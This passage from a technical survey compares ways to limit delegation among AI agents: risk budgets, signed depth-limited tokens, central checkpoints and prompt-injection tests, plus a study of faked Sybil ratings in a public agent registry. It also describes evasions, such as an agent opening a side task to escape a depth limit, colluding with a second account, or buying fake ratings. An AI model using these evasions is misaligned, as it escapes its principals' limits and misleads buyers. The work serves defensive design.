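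He also finds an advantage in depth. The agent at the top keeps its working notes for the whole job, so any error in them stays there. Suppose 2% of the items it reads are wrong. If it reads 100 findings directly, the chance that all of them are correct is 13%. If it instead reads ten summaries, each written by a helper from ten findings, the chance rises to 82%. After weighing this gain against the lost findings, He concludes that two or three layers, or a call depth of 1 or 2, are best for typical jobs. Even for ten quadrillion findings, the optimum is only nine layers.

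The calculation assumes that a summary of ten findings is no more likely to be wrong than a single finding. But C's stale prices would pass into B's report, so the real benefit is probably smaller. He also concedes that the model is too harsh in treating one wrong item as total failure, which exaggerates the case for depth. Existing systems are shallower still. Of 7,244 recorded sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, 7.8% used any helpers, and He found no deeper nesting, so a limit of 1 would not have affected any of them.

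### The chance of harm

Each agent that can spend money, send data or change files adds another opportunity for something to go wrong. The table compares the three quantities for the trees described earlier, assuming that each hop has a 3% chance of losing the intent and that each agent independently has a 0.5% chance of doing serious harm.

| Tree | Agents | Loss of intent at the deepest agent | Chance of at least one harmful act |
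|---|---|---|---|
| Single line, 10 hops | 11 | 26% | 5% |
| Fan-out 3, depth 3 | 40 | 9% | 18% |
| Fan-out 3, depth 5 | 364 | 14% | 84% |
| Fan-out 100, depth 2 | 10,101 | 6% | almost certain |

The shallowest tree best preserves the user's wishes, but it is also the most dangerous, because harm depends on how many agents can cause it. Most of those agents don't need the ability to cause harm, and under attenuation they would not receive it.

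Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, builds a control on the difference between creating an agent and giving it the power to act. Agents may create as many helpers as their computing budget allows, but they share a single risk budget for dangerous acts. It works as follows:

1. The principal specifies the harm to prevent, such as paying a fraudster, and sets a ceiling on its total probability, say 1%.
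2. Every new agent starts in a sandbox, where outside controls make that harm impossible. It can reason, read and create further sandboxed agents without touching the risk budget.
3. An agent that wants to do something potentially harmful asks a governor, a program that the agents cannot alter. The governor sets an upper bound on the probability that this particular act causes the harm.
4. If the bound fits within what remains of the budget, the governor deducts it and authorises one act with fixed details. Otherwise it refuses or asks for a narrower request.
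5. Once an agent has received permission to act, the deduction stands, and a retry needs a new one. An agent that someone cancels while it is still in the sandbox costs nothing.

Suppose three agents working for the user ask to make payments, and the governor assigns them risks of 0.4%, 0.5% and 0.3%. It approves the first two, which leaves 0.1% under the 1% ceiling, and rejects the third. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the approved payments carry a combined risk of at most 0.9%. This bound holds even if their failures are linked, and whether the agents are at depth 1 or depth 50. Wang's proof of the 1% ceiling therefore doesn't depend on a depth limit.

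Charging for the creation of agents would also respect the ceiling, but it would waste budget on agents that never do anything risky. Wang compared the two rules in a simulation with a 5% budget and a charge of 1% per agent. When every new agent was charged, the parent could create at most five candidates and choose the best. When only the chosen candidate was charged, the best number to create was fourteen, and the average result improved by about 6% after a deduction for the extra computing. The size of that gain depends on invented settings, but its direction doesn't, because the agents that act are always a subset of those that exist, so any plan the stricter rule permits still fits the budget.

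The governor's estimates must account for how each request reached it. Suppose half of all agents are harmless and the other half each carry a 2% risk. A monitor that reports 1% for every agent is right on average. But if parents handle the easy cases themselves and send only the difficult ones to the governor, the requests that reach it may all carry a 2% risk, and it will deduct half of what it should. This filtering can recur at every level of a tree.

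Wang also studies the case where there is no budget and agents pass on the authority to act. The risk depends mainly on the average number of helpers that receive authority from each agent that has it. If an agent creates three helpers and gives each a 20% chance of receiving authority, that average is 0.6. Lines of authority then tend to die out, and an average tree contains 2.5 agents able to do harm. If each of these agents has a 0.5% risk of causing harm, the chance of harm somewhere in the tree is 1.2%. That chance rises to 9.7% when the average is 1 and to 52% when it is 1.4.

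When each agent calls more than one other agent on average, making each agent safer hardly helps. Cutting the risk per agent from 0.5% to 0.001% leaves the total risk of an accident at 51%, because there is a 51% chance that the line of authority never ends, and an endless line eventually produces an accident. A depth limit removes this problem by making the tree finite, but it doesn't guarantee that the risk stays below a chosen level, as the wide, shallow tree in the table shows.

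The guarantee depends on the governor's estimates and the sandbox. Wang assumes the estimates are valid, but a trained monitor's score is not by itself a valid estimate. The scheme also needs separate limits on computing, because harmless agents can multiply indefinitely. Applying it to a market would be harder still, because A cannot put C in a sandbox when C runs on a stranger's server. Wang allows an agent to transfer part of its remaining risk budget to another, so A could give B an allowance of 0.3%, but A would then have to trust whoever runs the governor on B's side.

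### The case against a fixed limit

A depth limit is a guess about how many hops a job will need. If it is too low, it blocks useful work, and if it is too high, an agent that only delegates can run up costs before the limit stops it. In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) target pointless delegation directly. They built Volt, a coding agent that can start sub-agents, and worried that an agent might hand its whole task to a sub-agent with the same instructions, which would then do the same, so that no agent did any work.

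Volt's software therefore requires a sub-agent that wants to delegate to state what work it is handing off and what work it will keep. If it cannot name anything it is keeping, the software rejects the request and tells it to do the job itself. The rule doesn't apply to the first agent in the chain, to read-only agents that cannot start others, or to an agent that splits its work into parallel tasks. Ehrlich and Blackman argue that each handover must shrink the job, so the chain has to end even without a fixed depth limit. They saw no runaway delegation in their evaluation.

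That evaluation offered few opportunities for it. Ehrlich and Blackman used one benchmark, which tests whether a system can combine information from very long texts. Volt handled the tasks mostly by sending each item to a separate model call that had no tools and so could not delegate. They also did not compare Volt's results with and without the rule.

The argument for termination also has a gap, because a job can shrink very slowly, for instance if each agent keeps only the formatting of the final answer and passes on the rest. In a market, a middleman that adds nothing could truthfully say that it is keeping "project management", along with a tenth of the fee. If every middleman did this with B's $6 job, the fee would still be above one cent after sixty hops. The exemption for parallel work also means that the rule does not limit the width of the tree. Agents that split a task in two at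 each of ten levels produce a tree of 2,047 agents. The rule is useful against an agent stuck in a loop, but it sets no numerical limit on depth, cost or risk.

Ethereum's original rules let smart contracts, the programs on its blockchain, call one another up to a limit of 1,024 nested calls. *A survey of attacks on Ethereum smart contracts*, by Atzei, Bartoletti and Cimoli, describes how an attacker could exploit this limit. The attacker's program called itself until the chain of calls was almost full, then called the victim's program. If the victim then tried to make a call of its own, such as a payment, the call failed because the chain had reached its limit. A victim that didn't check for failure carried on as if it had paid. The survey cites an analysis that found about 28% of contracts skipped such checks, though not every omission was exploitable. According to the blog post *Devcon1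 and contract security*, Least Authority had outlined the attack in a security audit of Ethereum.

The attack stopped working on 18 October 2016, when Ethereum adopted new rules. The proposal, set out by Buterin (2016) in *EIP-150*, was mainly about raising the price of certain operations. It also changed how programs share gas, the units in which they pay for computation. A program may now pass on at most 63/64 of its remaining gas with each call. At depth d, a call that starts from G units can therefore have no more than

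G × (63/64)^d

After 44 nested calls, half the gas is gone, even before the programs use any for their own work. Buterin called this a "softer" restriction and estimated that it would cap nesting at about 340 calls. The cap depends on the gas limit and how much gas a call uses, and a later Ethereum proposal, *EIP-7686*, gives a figure of about 537. The old limit of 1,024 is still in the code, but no chain of calls can reach it.

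The change helped because a program can now judge from its gas alone whether it can make the calls it needs. Before, a program with plenty of gas could still fail because of what other programs had done earlier in the call chain. But Ethereum's *Proposals to adjust memory gas costs* describes the new rule as needlessly complicated, too hard on ordinary users and too easy on attackers.

The same attack could work on agents. Under a limit of 5, a hostile middleman could pass the request for the battery report through four accounts of its own and then hire B at depth 5. The limit would then stop B from buying prices from C. If B used old prices from memory instead, the user would get a bad report and the bad rating would go to B.

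A shrinking budget, however, suits smart contracts better than agents. If each agent had to keep 1/64 of the money it received, a cent of the user's $20 would still be left after 482 hops. If each had to keep a quarter, the money would last for 26 hops, by which point a 3% loss of intent per hop would have compounded to 55%. Smart contracts can tolerate hundreds of nested calls because they pass on exact instructions, while agents pass on descriptions in ordinary language. A fixed limit of a few hops therefore still makes sense for agents, but before accepting a job, each agent should be able to see from its credentials how many hops remain.

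## Protocol designs: carrying a limit from one agent to the next

An agent can know how many hops remain only if something reliable keeps count. When every agent in a chain runs inside one program, that program can keep the count. But if the agents belong to different companies, the count has to travel with the task, and each company has to respect it.

### Limits inside one program

Several popular agents can start helper agents, and their makers limit how deeply these can nest. Claude Code stops at five levels to keep the tree of helpers from growing out of control, according to Anthropic's release notes, *Week 24 · June 8–12, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, by default allows a depth of 1 and six open agent threads at once, according to OpenAI's documentation page *Subagents*.

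*Nested sub-agents and authentication*, part of the documentation for the open-source AI agent OpenClaw, explains how such a cap works. The default depth limit is 5, which is also the highest setting. The program records which agent started which, and an agent at the limit doesn't get the tool for starting others, so clever wording can't get the model past the limit. If the owner lowers the limit during a job, agents that are already running lose the tool too. Cancelling one agent also cancels everything below it.

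By default, each OpenClaw agent may have five active children, so a full tree five levels deep would hold 3,906 agents. OpenClaw also caps simultaneous runs at eight, but this doesn't shrink the tree because the cap applies separately to each agent that starts others. Lowering the depth limit to 2 reduces the maximum to 31.

AgentNet, a small marketplace, lists a tighter set of limits in *A2A Protocol*, a description of its own product. (The product shares its name with Google's protocol.) Agents may hire one another up to five hops deep, and each hire receives a reduced budget and the same chain number. The platform checks each chain for loops and stops it at 15 model calls, settling payment for the work done so far. A five-hop chain has six agents, so 15 calls allow each two or three, and the cap on calls may well stop a job before the depth limit does. The loop check relies on agents'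 identities, so an operator with several accounts could probably evade it. AgentNet gives no test results for these limits.

AgentNet can apply them because its own software executes every hop. OpenClaw, Codex and Claude Code have the same advantage.

### What changes between companies

If B runs on a stranger's server, A can't take a tool away from it. B has to receive the limit with the job, be unable to raise it, and pass what is left of it to C. C also needs a way to check what the user originally allowed without relying on B.

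*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, concludes that existing permission systems work well within one organisation but leave large gaps when agents delegate across organisations. Many services have lacked even basic checks. In 2025 the security company Knostic scanned about 2,000 servers that offer tools to agents through MCP and found that none of them checked who was calling.

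Most proposals build on attenuation, and South describes two ways to apply it. In the online version, B asks a central server for a weaker credential to give to C. The server can refuse a handover that goes too deep and can cancel credentials later, but every handover has to wait for the server, and all three companies have to accept the same one. In the offline version, B itself makes the weaker credential from the one it holds, and cryptography prevents B from making a stronger one.

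Tomašev and colleagues proposed an offline credential based on macaroons, a format that Google researchers helped to develop in 2014. But Prakash (2026) points out in *AIP* that checking a macaroon requires the secret that produced it. Anyone with that secret could also forge a macaroon, so in an agent market, every seller that checked the user's permission could fake it.

### A limit inside a signed token

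Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) uses public-key signatures instead. Each party signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't create a new one. The credential is a token made of signed blocks, and each handover adds a block to the end.

In the battery example, suppose that C is an agent and that the user allows a maximum depth of 2. The purchase would run like this:

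1. The user's system signs the opening block. It permits buying research and data, caps spending at $20, expires in 30 minutes and sets the maximum depth to 2. If the user had left the depth at its default, it would be 3.
2. A adds a block that names B, lowers the cap to $6 and gives a purpose, such as "report on the home battery market". A signs the block and sends the token with the job.
3. B adds a block that names C, permits only data purchases and lowers the cap to 40 cents. B must also state a purpose.
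4. C's software fetches the public key of the user's system from its web domain and checks the whole chain. The signatures must be valid, no block may permit more than the one before it, the token must still be in date, and there may be no more than two handovers. The token passes, and C accepts the job.

Suppose C wants to hire a fourth agent, D, to tidy the price data. C adds a third handover block and sends the token to D. D's software counts three handovers against a maximum of two and refuses the job. C can't raise the maximum because it is set in the opening block, and changing that block would invalidate the signature of the user's system. C can tidy the data itself or return it as it is.

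When the work is finished, C can add a completion block with its cost and a digital fingerprint of the result. If the finished token comes back to A, A learns that C supplied part of the report, which an ordinary rating of B would not reveal. But because C writes the completion block about its own work, the signature proves who made the claim, not that it is true. To confirm the claim, B or an outside checker would have to verify the work and sign as well.

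Prakash tried six kinds of attack on AIP, 100 times each, and the software rejected all 600 attempts. One kind attempted a second handover when the maximum depth was 1. An ordinary signed token, which doesn't track depth, allowed that attack and handovers that gave no purpose, but stopped the other four kinds. Repeating the same few attacks shows that the checks work as written, but not that an inventive attacker would fail.

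The checks take very little time. Verifying a token with five handovers took less than a millisecond. In ten trials in which one agent delegated to another, both running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, AIP added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to a job of about 2.7 seconds. Prakash ran everything on a single computer and has not tried the protocol between organisations.

AIP also assumes that whoever checks the token does so honestly. Here the checker is D, a seller that would earn a fee by accepting the job. If D ignores the limit, the token can't stop it from working for C. The limit still matters if D later needs to present the token to an honest third party, such as a service that holds the user's files.

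### Limits held at a central checkpoint

Three other designs send each agent's requests through a checkpoint outside the language model. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) treats depth as one of several limits on a task. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) keeps a central graph of who has delegated to whom. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a short-lived permission for each tool call and lets agents pass weaker versions of it to one another. The table compares how the four designs limit depth and how their developers tested delegation.

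| Design | Depth rule | Tests involving delegation |
|---|---|---|
| AIP (Prakash) | Maximum in the opening block, 3 by default | 100 attempts to exceed a limit of 1, all rejected |
| Bounded Agents (Muruaga) | One of six limits on a task | 99 scenarios with chains of 2 to 8 hops, all decided as expected |
| Overlaying Governance (Ibrahim and Li) | Optional, and not part of the core model | Speed tests with at most two handovers after the first agent |
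| AGENTCAP (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao) | Set separately for each delegation rule, 3 in the example | Nine attempts to expand or reuse delegated authority, all rejected |

Besides depth, Muruaga's delegation budget limits the reach of possible damage, the number of irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, the mixing of separate domains and the computing cost. Agents can't negotiate these limits, which can only stay the same or fall as the task moves down the chain.

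Muruaga also defines attenuation precisely. An agent's scope consists of the resources it may use (R), the actions it may take (A), the classes of data it may see (D) and the combinations of actions it may not perform (X). When one agent hires another, the new agent's scope is

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

where 1 stands for the hiring agent's scope and 2 for the scope that the new agent's role normally carries. Permissions survive only if they are on both lists, while prohibitions accumulate. If A may use the web, data shops and the user's email, and a research agent's role covers the web, data shops and spreadsheets, B gets the web and data shops.

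To limit damage, the operator gives each resource a score from 0 to 1 for how much harm its misuse could do. An agent can reach a resource only if it is in the agent's scope and

damage score ≤ agent's ceiling − amount already used

Muruaga proves that the set of resources that meet this condition never grows from one hop to the next. This holds because each agent's scope and ceiling are no larger than those of the agent that hired it, and each agent inherits whatever its hirer has already used up.

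The proof allows the set of resources an agent can reach to stay the same size from one agent to the next, but Muruaga's default settings cut the ceiling by 30% at each hop. If A has an unused ceiling of 0.9, B's ceiling is 0.63, C's is 0.44 and D's is 0.31. In Muruaga's examples, a customer's personal record scores 0.72, a shared document 0.40 and a calendar entry 0.14. A could reach all three, B and C only the document and the calendar, and D only the calendar. The theorem compares each agent with the one that hired it, so it doesn't by itself limit the combined damage from fifty agents hired side by side.

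The ban on combinations addresses harm that arises only when permissions are used together. An agent that may read confidential files and may also email outsiders can leak the files without exceeding either permission. Muruaga's checkpoint records what every agent in the session has done and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden pair or sequence. He proves that this prevents every harmful outcome that requires such a combination, provided the list of forbidden combinations is complete and the checkpoint handles requests one at a time. If it handled requests from two agents at the same moment, it could approve both before recording either.

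The 99 delegation scenarios make up only 3% of Muruaga's 3,154 test cases. Most of the rest concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. In one benchmark, the checkpoint blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair from the list, about 40% of those attempts succeeded. Of 510 attacks aimed at direct harm, 60% succeeded even with the full list, because they needed only one action that the agent was allowed to take. The protection also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed in a separate benchmark, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human could approve risky actions and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

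Ibrahim and Li rely less on credentials than on a live record of relationships. When an agent requests a file, the checkpoint checks for an unbroken chain of delegations to the agent from a person who is allowed to see that file. The agent must also have an active session in the right part of the organisation. They prove that no agent gains access without both, and that adding agents to the system leaves people's own permissions unchanged. Removing one delegation from the record cuts off every agent that depends on it and has no other valid chain.

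A depth bound is optional in this scheme. A bound of 0 lets a user appoint an agent but doesn't let the agent delegate, and a bound of 1 allows one handover. Ibrahim and Li say a designer can add the bound by writing a separate rule for each level, but they leave it out of their core model. In their speed tests, on graphs of up to 786,000 relationships, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. In the largest graphs, the average check took about twice as long as it did without agents, because a minority of checks were slow. The test chains were short, so these results are weak evidence of how long it would take to check long ones.

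AGENTCAP combines a depth limit with a private trust score. For each pair of agent types, a policy states whether one may delegate to the other and how deep the chain may go. An agent that delegates must pass on permission for the same action on the same resource, with no more time or budget than it has and fewer remaining hops. Under a limit of 3, the number of hops might fall from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0, or an agent might set it straight to 0 to forbid further delegation. Each time an agent presents its permission, the checkpoint verifies every handover back to the original permission and checks that nobody has cancelled any of them.

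Every agent in AGENTCAP starts with a trust score of 0.8. A refused request or suspicious result cuts the score by 30%, and a normal result closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. After two such incidents in a row, an agent loses permission to change anything, and after three, the checkpoint isolates it. In the example policy for a bank, an agent needs a score of at least 0.8 to send money. One incident would lower a new agent's score to 0.56, and it would need 79 normal results to qualify again. The checkpoint's operator calculates the score from events it observes, so outsiders can't inflate it with fake ratings. However, a buyer can't use the score to judge a seller that has never worked there.

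Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran their largest tests on prompt injection. On one benchmark, AGENTCAP cut the share of successful attacks from 46% to 5% for agents using OpenAI's GPT-4o and from 33% to zero with GPT-5.4, in a single run of each. They leave delegation between independently run agents to future work. Ibrahim and Li likewise assume one central authority that every agent can reach, so companies that trade with strangers would first have to agree on who runs it.

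### How the limits fail between companies

None of these designs prevents an agent from starting a new task outside the chain. Suppose A hires B under a maximum depth of 1. B can accept the job, open a separate task in its own name and pay C from its own wallet. C receives a valid token whose opening block comes from B, so it can't tell that it is working at depth 2 for A. Muruaga tested a similar trick, in which an attacker reads data in one session and sends it out in another. The checkpoint let the attack through because it keeps a separate history for each session.

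B can do this without being dishonest. An x402 payment doesn't require a delegation token, so paying a supplier directly is the ordinary way to buy data, and B's operator may regard its suppliers as its own business. The limit therefore restricts how far agents can pass on the user's authority, but it doesn't stop them from passing on the work. C can't open the user's mailbox or spend from her account, yet C's stale prices can still end up in her report. To prevent that, A would need a contract that requires B to disclose its suppliers, and some way to check that B complies.

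Parallel work creates a separate problem for budgets. AIP's spending caps apply to each token and don't keep a running total. B could give each of ten sellers a $6 token, and all ten would pass the check even though B's own cap is $6. Prakash leaves the total to whatever software runs the agents. AGENTCAP's rule similarly compares each agent's budget with its parent's, but doesn't require the children's combined budgets to stay within the parent's. Muruaga's checkpoint deducts from the budget before each action, which requires a single ledger shared by all the agents.

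A wallet that A loads with exactly $6 can serve as that ledger for a spending limit. Other limits, such as the number of emails an agent may send or records it may read, have no equivalent that works across companies.

Cancelling a job is also slow. South calls revocation "largely unsolved" for credentials that agents restrict offline, because the user cannot immediately cancel copies that B has already passed on. AIP relies mainly on tokens that expire within an hour. If the user cancels the battery report with 25 minutes left on the token, an agent that makes one request per second could still send 1,500. Standards in development would broadcast a cancellation to every company involved, but each company would have to support them.

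Until then, South suggests limiting how many times an agent may use a credential as well as how long it lasts. A credential good for forty uses would limit the damage to forty queries, however late the cancellation arrived. But C can count only the queries it receives, so if ten data sellers accept the same credential and don't share their counts, B could make four hundred.

Finally, an agent can misuse a credential without breaking any of the credential's limits. Suppose B spends the 40 cents on worthless data from a second account that B's operator controls. The chain has two hops, the spending is under the cap, and the stated purpose is plausible. According to Prakash, AIP cannot prevent misuse of granted permissions or collusion between agents.

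AGENTCAP goes a little further by checking where important details come from. If the user asks an agent to pay a bill, and a document the agent reads contains an attacker's account number, the checkpoint blocks the payment because that number appears only in untrusted material. This protects B from being tricked, but it doesn't protect A from B, because B's operator writes the policy that decides which sources to trust. A might detect the scheme from C's trust score, but only if A knows that C took part and C's ratings come from real customers.

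## Observation: ratings in a public registry of AI agents

A trust score protects a buyer only if the ratings behind it come from real customers. ERC-8004 lets outsiders check this, because every registration and rating is recorded on a public blockchain. Xiong and colleagues examined the records on three networks: Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain, a low-fee network associated with the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. They found few agents that offered a service and very few ratings they could connect to a purchase.

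### What the researchers collected

The study covers the period from the standard's launch in January 2026 to 13 May 2026. Xiong and colleagues extracted the registrations, transfers, updates and ratings from the blockchains and downloaded the files those entries point to. They also collected payments in USDC, a dollar stablecoin, that had the form of an x402 payment.

| Network | Registered agents | With a valid file and a declared service | Ratings | Reviewers | Rated agents |
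|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 3% | 3,058 | 618 | 1,559 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 4% | 29,444 | 76 | 4,310 |
| Base | 50,985 | 15% | 122,798 | 3,073 | 28,592 |

The totals are 173,473 registrations and about 155,300 ratings. Ramji and colleagues cite the same study as reporting fewer than 4,000 ratings in total, but that number matches only the Ethereum figure.

Agents do their work on private servers, so the blockchain doesn't show what a buyer asked for or whether the result was good. Xiong and colleagues therefore couldn't compare ratings with the quality of the work, and could only test whether the ratings had the properties an informative score needs. The validation registry was not yet running on these networks, so their results describe a market without independent checks of the work.

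The registry has kept growing. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 ratings across 26 networks on 3 August 2026. They took their totals from a public registry interface instead of the blockchain records, and some of their figures for single networks are lower than those Xiong and colleagues found three months earlier. The two studies together therefore show roughly how large the registry is, but not how fast it is growing.

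### Registrations without agents

An owner can register an agent before it exists, which creates a placeholder, an entry with no working agent behind it. On Ethereum, 53% of registrations had no link to the file that should list the agent's services, compared with 37% on Base and 9% on BNB Smart Chain. Owners who added a link later usually did so within a day, so entries that still lack one after that will probably never get one.

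On BNB Smart Chain, about four in five agents have a valid file, but few of those files list any service. One description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", appears on 49,187 agents, almost all of them on that network.

In their abstract, Xiong and colleagues describe the 3%, 4% and 15% of agents in the table as having a "live" service. But they counted every agent with a valid file that declares a service, so the share that would answer a request may be lower.

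Ownership is also concentrated. The 50 addresses that received the most registrations on each network, 150 in all, received 28% of the total. Some of these addresses belong to platforms that register agents for their users, so the 150 addresses don't necessarily correspond to 150 operators. An account associated with one platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. Another platform, Olas, keeps 605 identities in a shared contract and links each to a different service.

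*Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), a survey since updated with registry data, describes two ways people inflate the number of registered agents. Some register one agent from each of many wallets, a pattern typical of people hoping to collect free tokens that a project gives early users. Others register dozens of agents from each of a few wallets. A cap on registrations per wallet would stop only the second group.

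A separate dataset supports these findings for Ethereum. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Yulin Liu, 2026) records the first 10,000 agents there, all of which appeared within eight hours on 29 January. They belonged to 394 wallets, and the ten largest owners held 51% of the agents. About ten weeks later, 7,856 agents still had no link to a file. Of the 2,144 links that existed, only 72 led to a file that software could read, and most of the rest led to ordinary web pages or errors.

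These agents are also part of the larger study, so the two samples are not independent. But Liu collected the data separately and also found that many registrations were blank. Registrations from the first day were blank more often than later ones. If 53% of all Ethereum registrations were blank by May, only about 40% of those made after the first 10,000 were.

### Ratings on different scales

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that a score must meet before a buyer can rely on it:

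- The ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A few hostile ratings cannot move the score wherever the attacker wants.
- Each rating reflects a real dealing between the reviewer and the agent.
- Faking the score costs more than the faker can gain.

They apply the conditions to the plain average of all an agent's ratings, the simplest score that a buyer could compute.

The average fails the first condition because ERC-8004 lets a reviewer enter almost any number under any label. It is designed this way so that one registry can hold star ratings, uptime percentages, response times and revenue in dollars. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of those were revenue figures.

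Such outliers make up less than 1% of Base's ratings, and a buyer could easily discard them. Ratings that look normal but were given on different scales are harder to catch. On Ethereum, half of the 19 ratings labelled "review" were 4 or lower, while a quarter were 86 or higher, which suggests that some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100. Suppose agent B, the research agent from the battery example, has nine ratings of 90 and then a customer gives it five stars out of five. The registry records a 5, and B's average falls to 81.5.

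Filtering by label doesn't solve this, because reviewers use the same label in different ways. Some record "reachable" as 1 or 0, for yes or no, and others give it a score. Xiong and colleagues also compared the scores of agents registered on more than one network and found no significant correlation between them.

### How many ratings it takes to move a score

The contract accepts values as large as 10^38, positive or negative, so one rating can move an average to any level. To move an agent with n ratings and an average of m to a target τ, an attacker enters

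(n + 1)τ − n·m

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. Similarly, a single rating of −20,000 would cancel B's two hundred perfect ratings.

A buyer can block this attack by ignoring values outside a fixed range. The attacker then needs more ratings. If k fake ratings all have the maximum value vmax, the new average is (n·m + k·vmax)/(n + k). Setting this to at least τ and solving for k gives

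k = n(τ − m)/(vmax − τ), rounded up

Suppose B has 10 ratings with an average of 80, the maximum is 100 and buyers require 90. Then k = 10 × 10/10 = 10, so ten fake ratings of 100 bring the average to 90. With 1,000 honest ratings, B would need 1,000 fakes. Once ratings are capped, a long record protects the score, but few agents have a long record. The average rated agent had two ratings on Ethereum, about four on Base and seven on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues calculated that the median agent on each network needed one fake rating to reach 90.

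Damaging a rival takes less effort than promoting oneself when the threshold is near the top of the scale. An agent with ten ratings and an average of 85 needs five fake 100s to reach a threshold of 90. If its average is 95, a single zero drops it to 86. Attackers don't need extra accounts, because the registry lets one wallet rate the same agent repeatedly. One wallet on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

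### Ratings without purchases

A reviewer may attach proof of payment or a reference to a task, but the registry doesn't require or check either. Xiong and colleagues found that 98.7% of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and 100% on BNB Smart Chain had neither.

Reviewers might have bought something without attaching the proof. The best test would be to look for an earlier payment from each reviewer to the agent it rated. Xiong and colleagues couldn't do this reliably, because several agents may share one wallet and some payments pass through an escrow account that serves many sellers. They used a weaker test on Base, checking whether the reviewer's address had ever sent an x402 payment to anyone. Only 6.2% of reviewers had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings.

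So at most about one Base rating in twenty can be backed by an x402 payment from the reviewer's own address. Some honest customers would fail this test because they paid from a different wallet, paid by another method or used a free service. An automated monitor can also truthfully report that an agent is online without buying anything from it.

It is harder to find an innocent explanation for which agents were rated. Of the 28,592 agents with ratings on Base, 11,800 had no link to a registration file, so a customer could not have used the registry to find out what they sold or how to contact them. Only 4,495 of the rated agents had a valid file that declared a service.

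### What a fake rating costs

Submitting a rating costs only the network fee. The median fee was $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum. Since the median agent needed one fake rating, these are also the median costs of an attack. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times the cost of the attack. The mean was higher, at $16.74, because a few agents earned far more.

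The $0.70 figure covers only agents with at least one payment that Xiong and colleagues could trace to them. Most registered agents have no recorded payments, so an attacker might gain nothing by faking their scores. Past revenue is also only a rough estimate of what a fake score would earn, since that depends on how many buyers choose a seller by its score. The figure excludes escrow payments and payments into shared wallets, however, so the agents it covers may have earned more.

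The gap is so wide that these uncertainties hardly matter. In the battery example, B could buy its ten fake ratings on Base for 2.7 cents, and the revenue from one extra $6 report would pay for more than 2,000 such ratings. A seller in this registry can therefore have a good score without the good conduct that Gatta and colleagues assumed it reflected.

### Reviewers with a common source of money

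Owners can get around the ban on rating their own agents by opening new wallets. A new wallet needs a small amount of the network's own currency to pay fees, and somebody has to send it. To find groups of wallets that one party might control, Xiong and colleagues identified the first sender of funds to each reviewer's wallet, then that sender's first sender, and so on back to the origin. They grouped reviewers with the same origin, and merged groups across networks if the same address had funded both.

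They flagged the reviewers in these groups as Sybil identities and then recalculated every agent's score without the flagged ratings.

| Network | Reviewers flagged | Ratings flagged | Rated agents left with no rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% |

Wallets funded from the same source may be controlled by different people. Exchanges often pay many customers from one wallet, so the method would group two strangers who each withdrew their first coins from the same exchange into new wallets. Tracing the money back several steps makes such false matches more likely, because many separate trails may lead back to one exchange. A platform that gives its customers a little starting money would have the same effect.

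Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders because these often serve unrelated users. Exchanges also fund unrelated users, but their wallets are usually ordinary accounts, and the paper describes no step that removes them. The flagged reviewers may therefore include many honest ones. The body of the paper calls the groups "candidate" campaigns, which fits the evidence better than the abstract's statement that these reviewers "exhibit coordinated Sybil behavior".

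To support the flags, they examined how the groups behaved. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, including 6,295 within 24 hours. Nearly three quarters of those ratings were exactly 70. On Ethereum, nine wallets with a common funder gave 90 ratings to three agents, and 89% of the ratings were 100.

Customers who merely used the same exchange would be unlikely to behave like this. The group of 20 also wrote roughly three quarters of all ratings on BNB Smart Chain, so the finding that a few coordinated wallets dominate that network's ratings doesn't depend on how the method treats exchanges.

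The evidence for Base is less complete. Eighty wallets there each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them never made another transaction. This looks like a single automated program, but it accounts for less than 1% of Base's ratings. The money for these wallets came through a smart contract. The main method ignores funders of that type, and the researchers found the group only by tracing the contract's operator. The method can therefore miss coordinated reviewers as well as flag honest ones, and the true share on Base could be higher or lower than 90.6%.

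On Base, the method flagged 92.6% of ratings with proof of payment, the same share as for ratings without any evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that an attached proof is weak evidence that a rating is genuine, because nobody verifies it. But 669 of the ratings with proof cited a specific x402 payment, and 668 of those payments had gone into the same escrow account. The payments were real, though the records don't show which agent finally received the money. Either coordinated groups paid to make their ratings look authentic, or the method flagged some paying customers.

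Removing the flagged ratings didn't always lower the scores of agents that also had other ratings. The median change was a drop of 11 points on Ethereum, a rise of 9 on BNB Smart Chain and almost nothing on Base. Fake ratings on Ethereum seem to serve sellers who want customers. Among Ethereum's rated agents with a valid file and a declared service, 81% had flagged ratings, and those that also had other ratings lost a median of 16 points. On Base, the flagged ratings covered nearly all kinds of agents equally, including those with no file. Whoever posted them may have cared more about creating activity than about promoting a particular seller.

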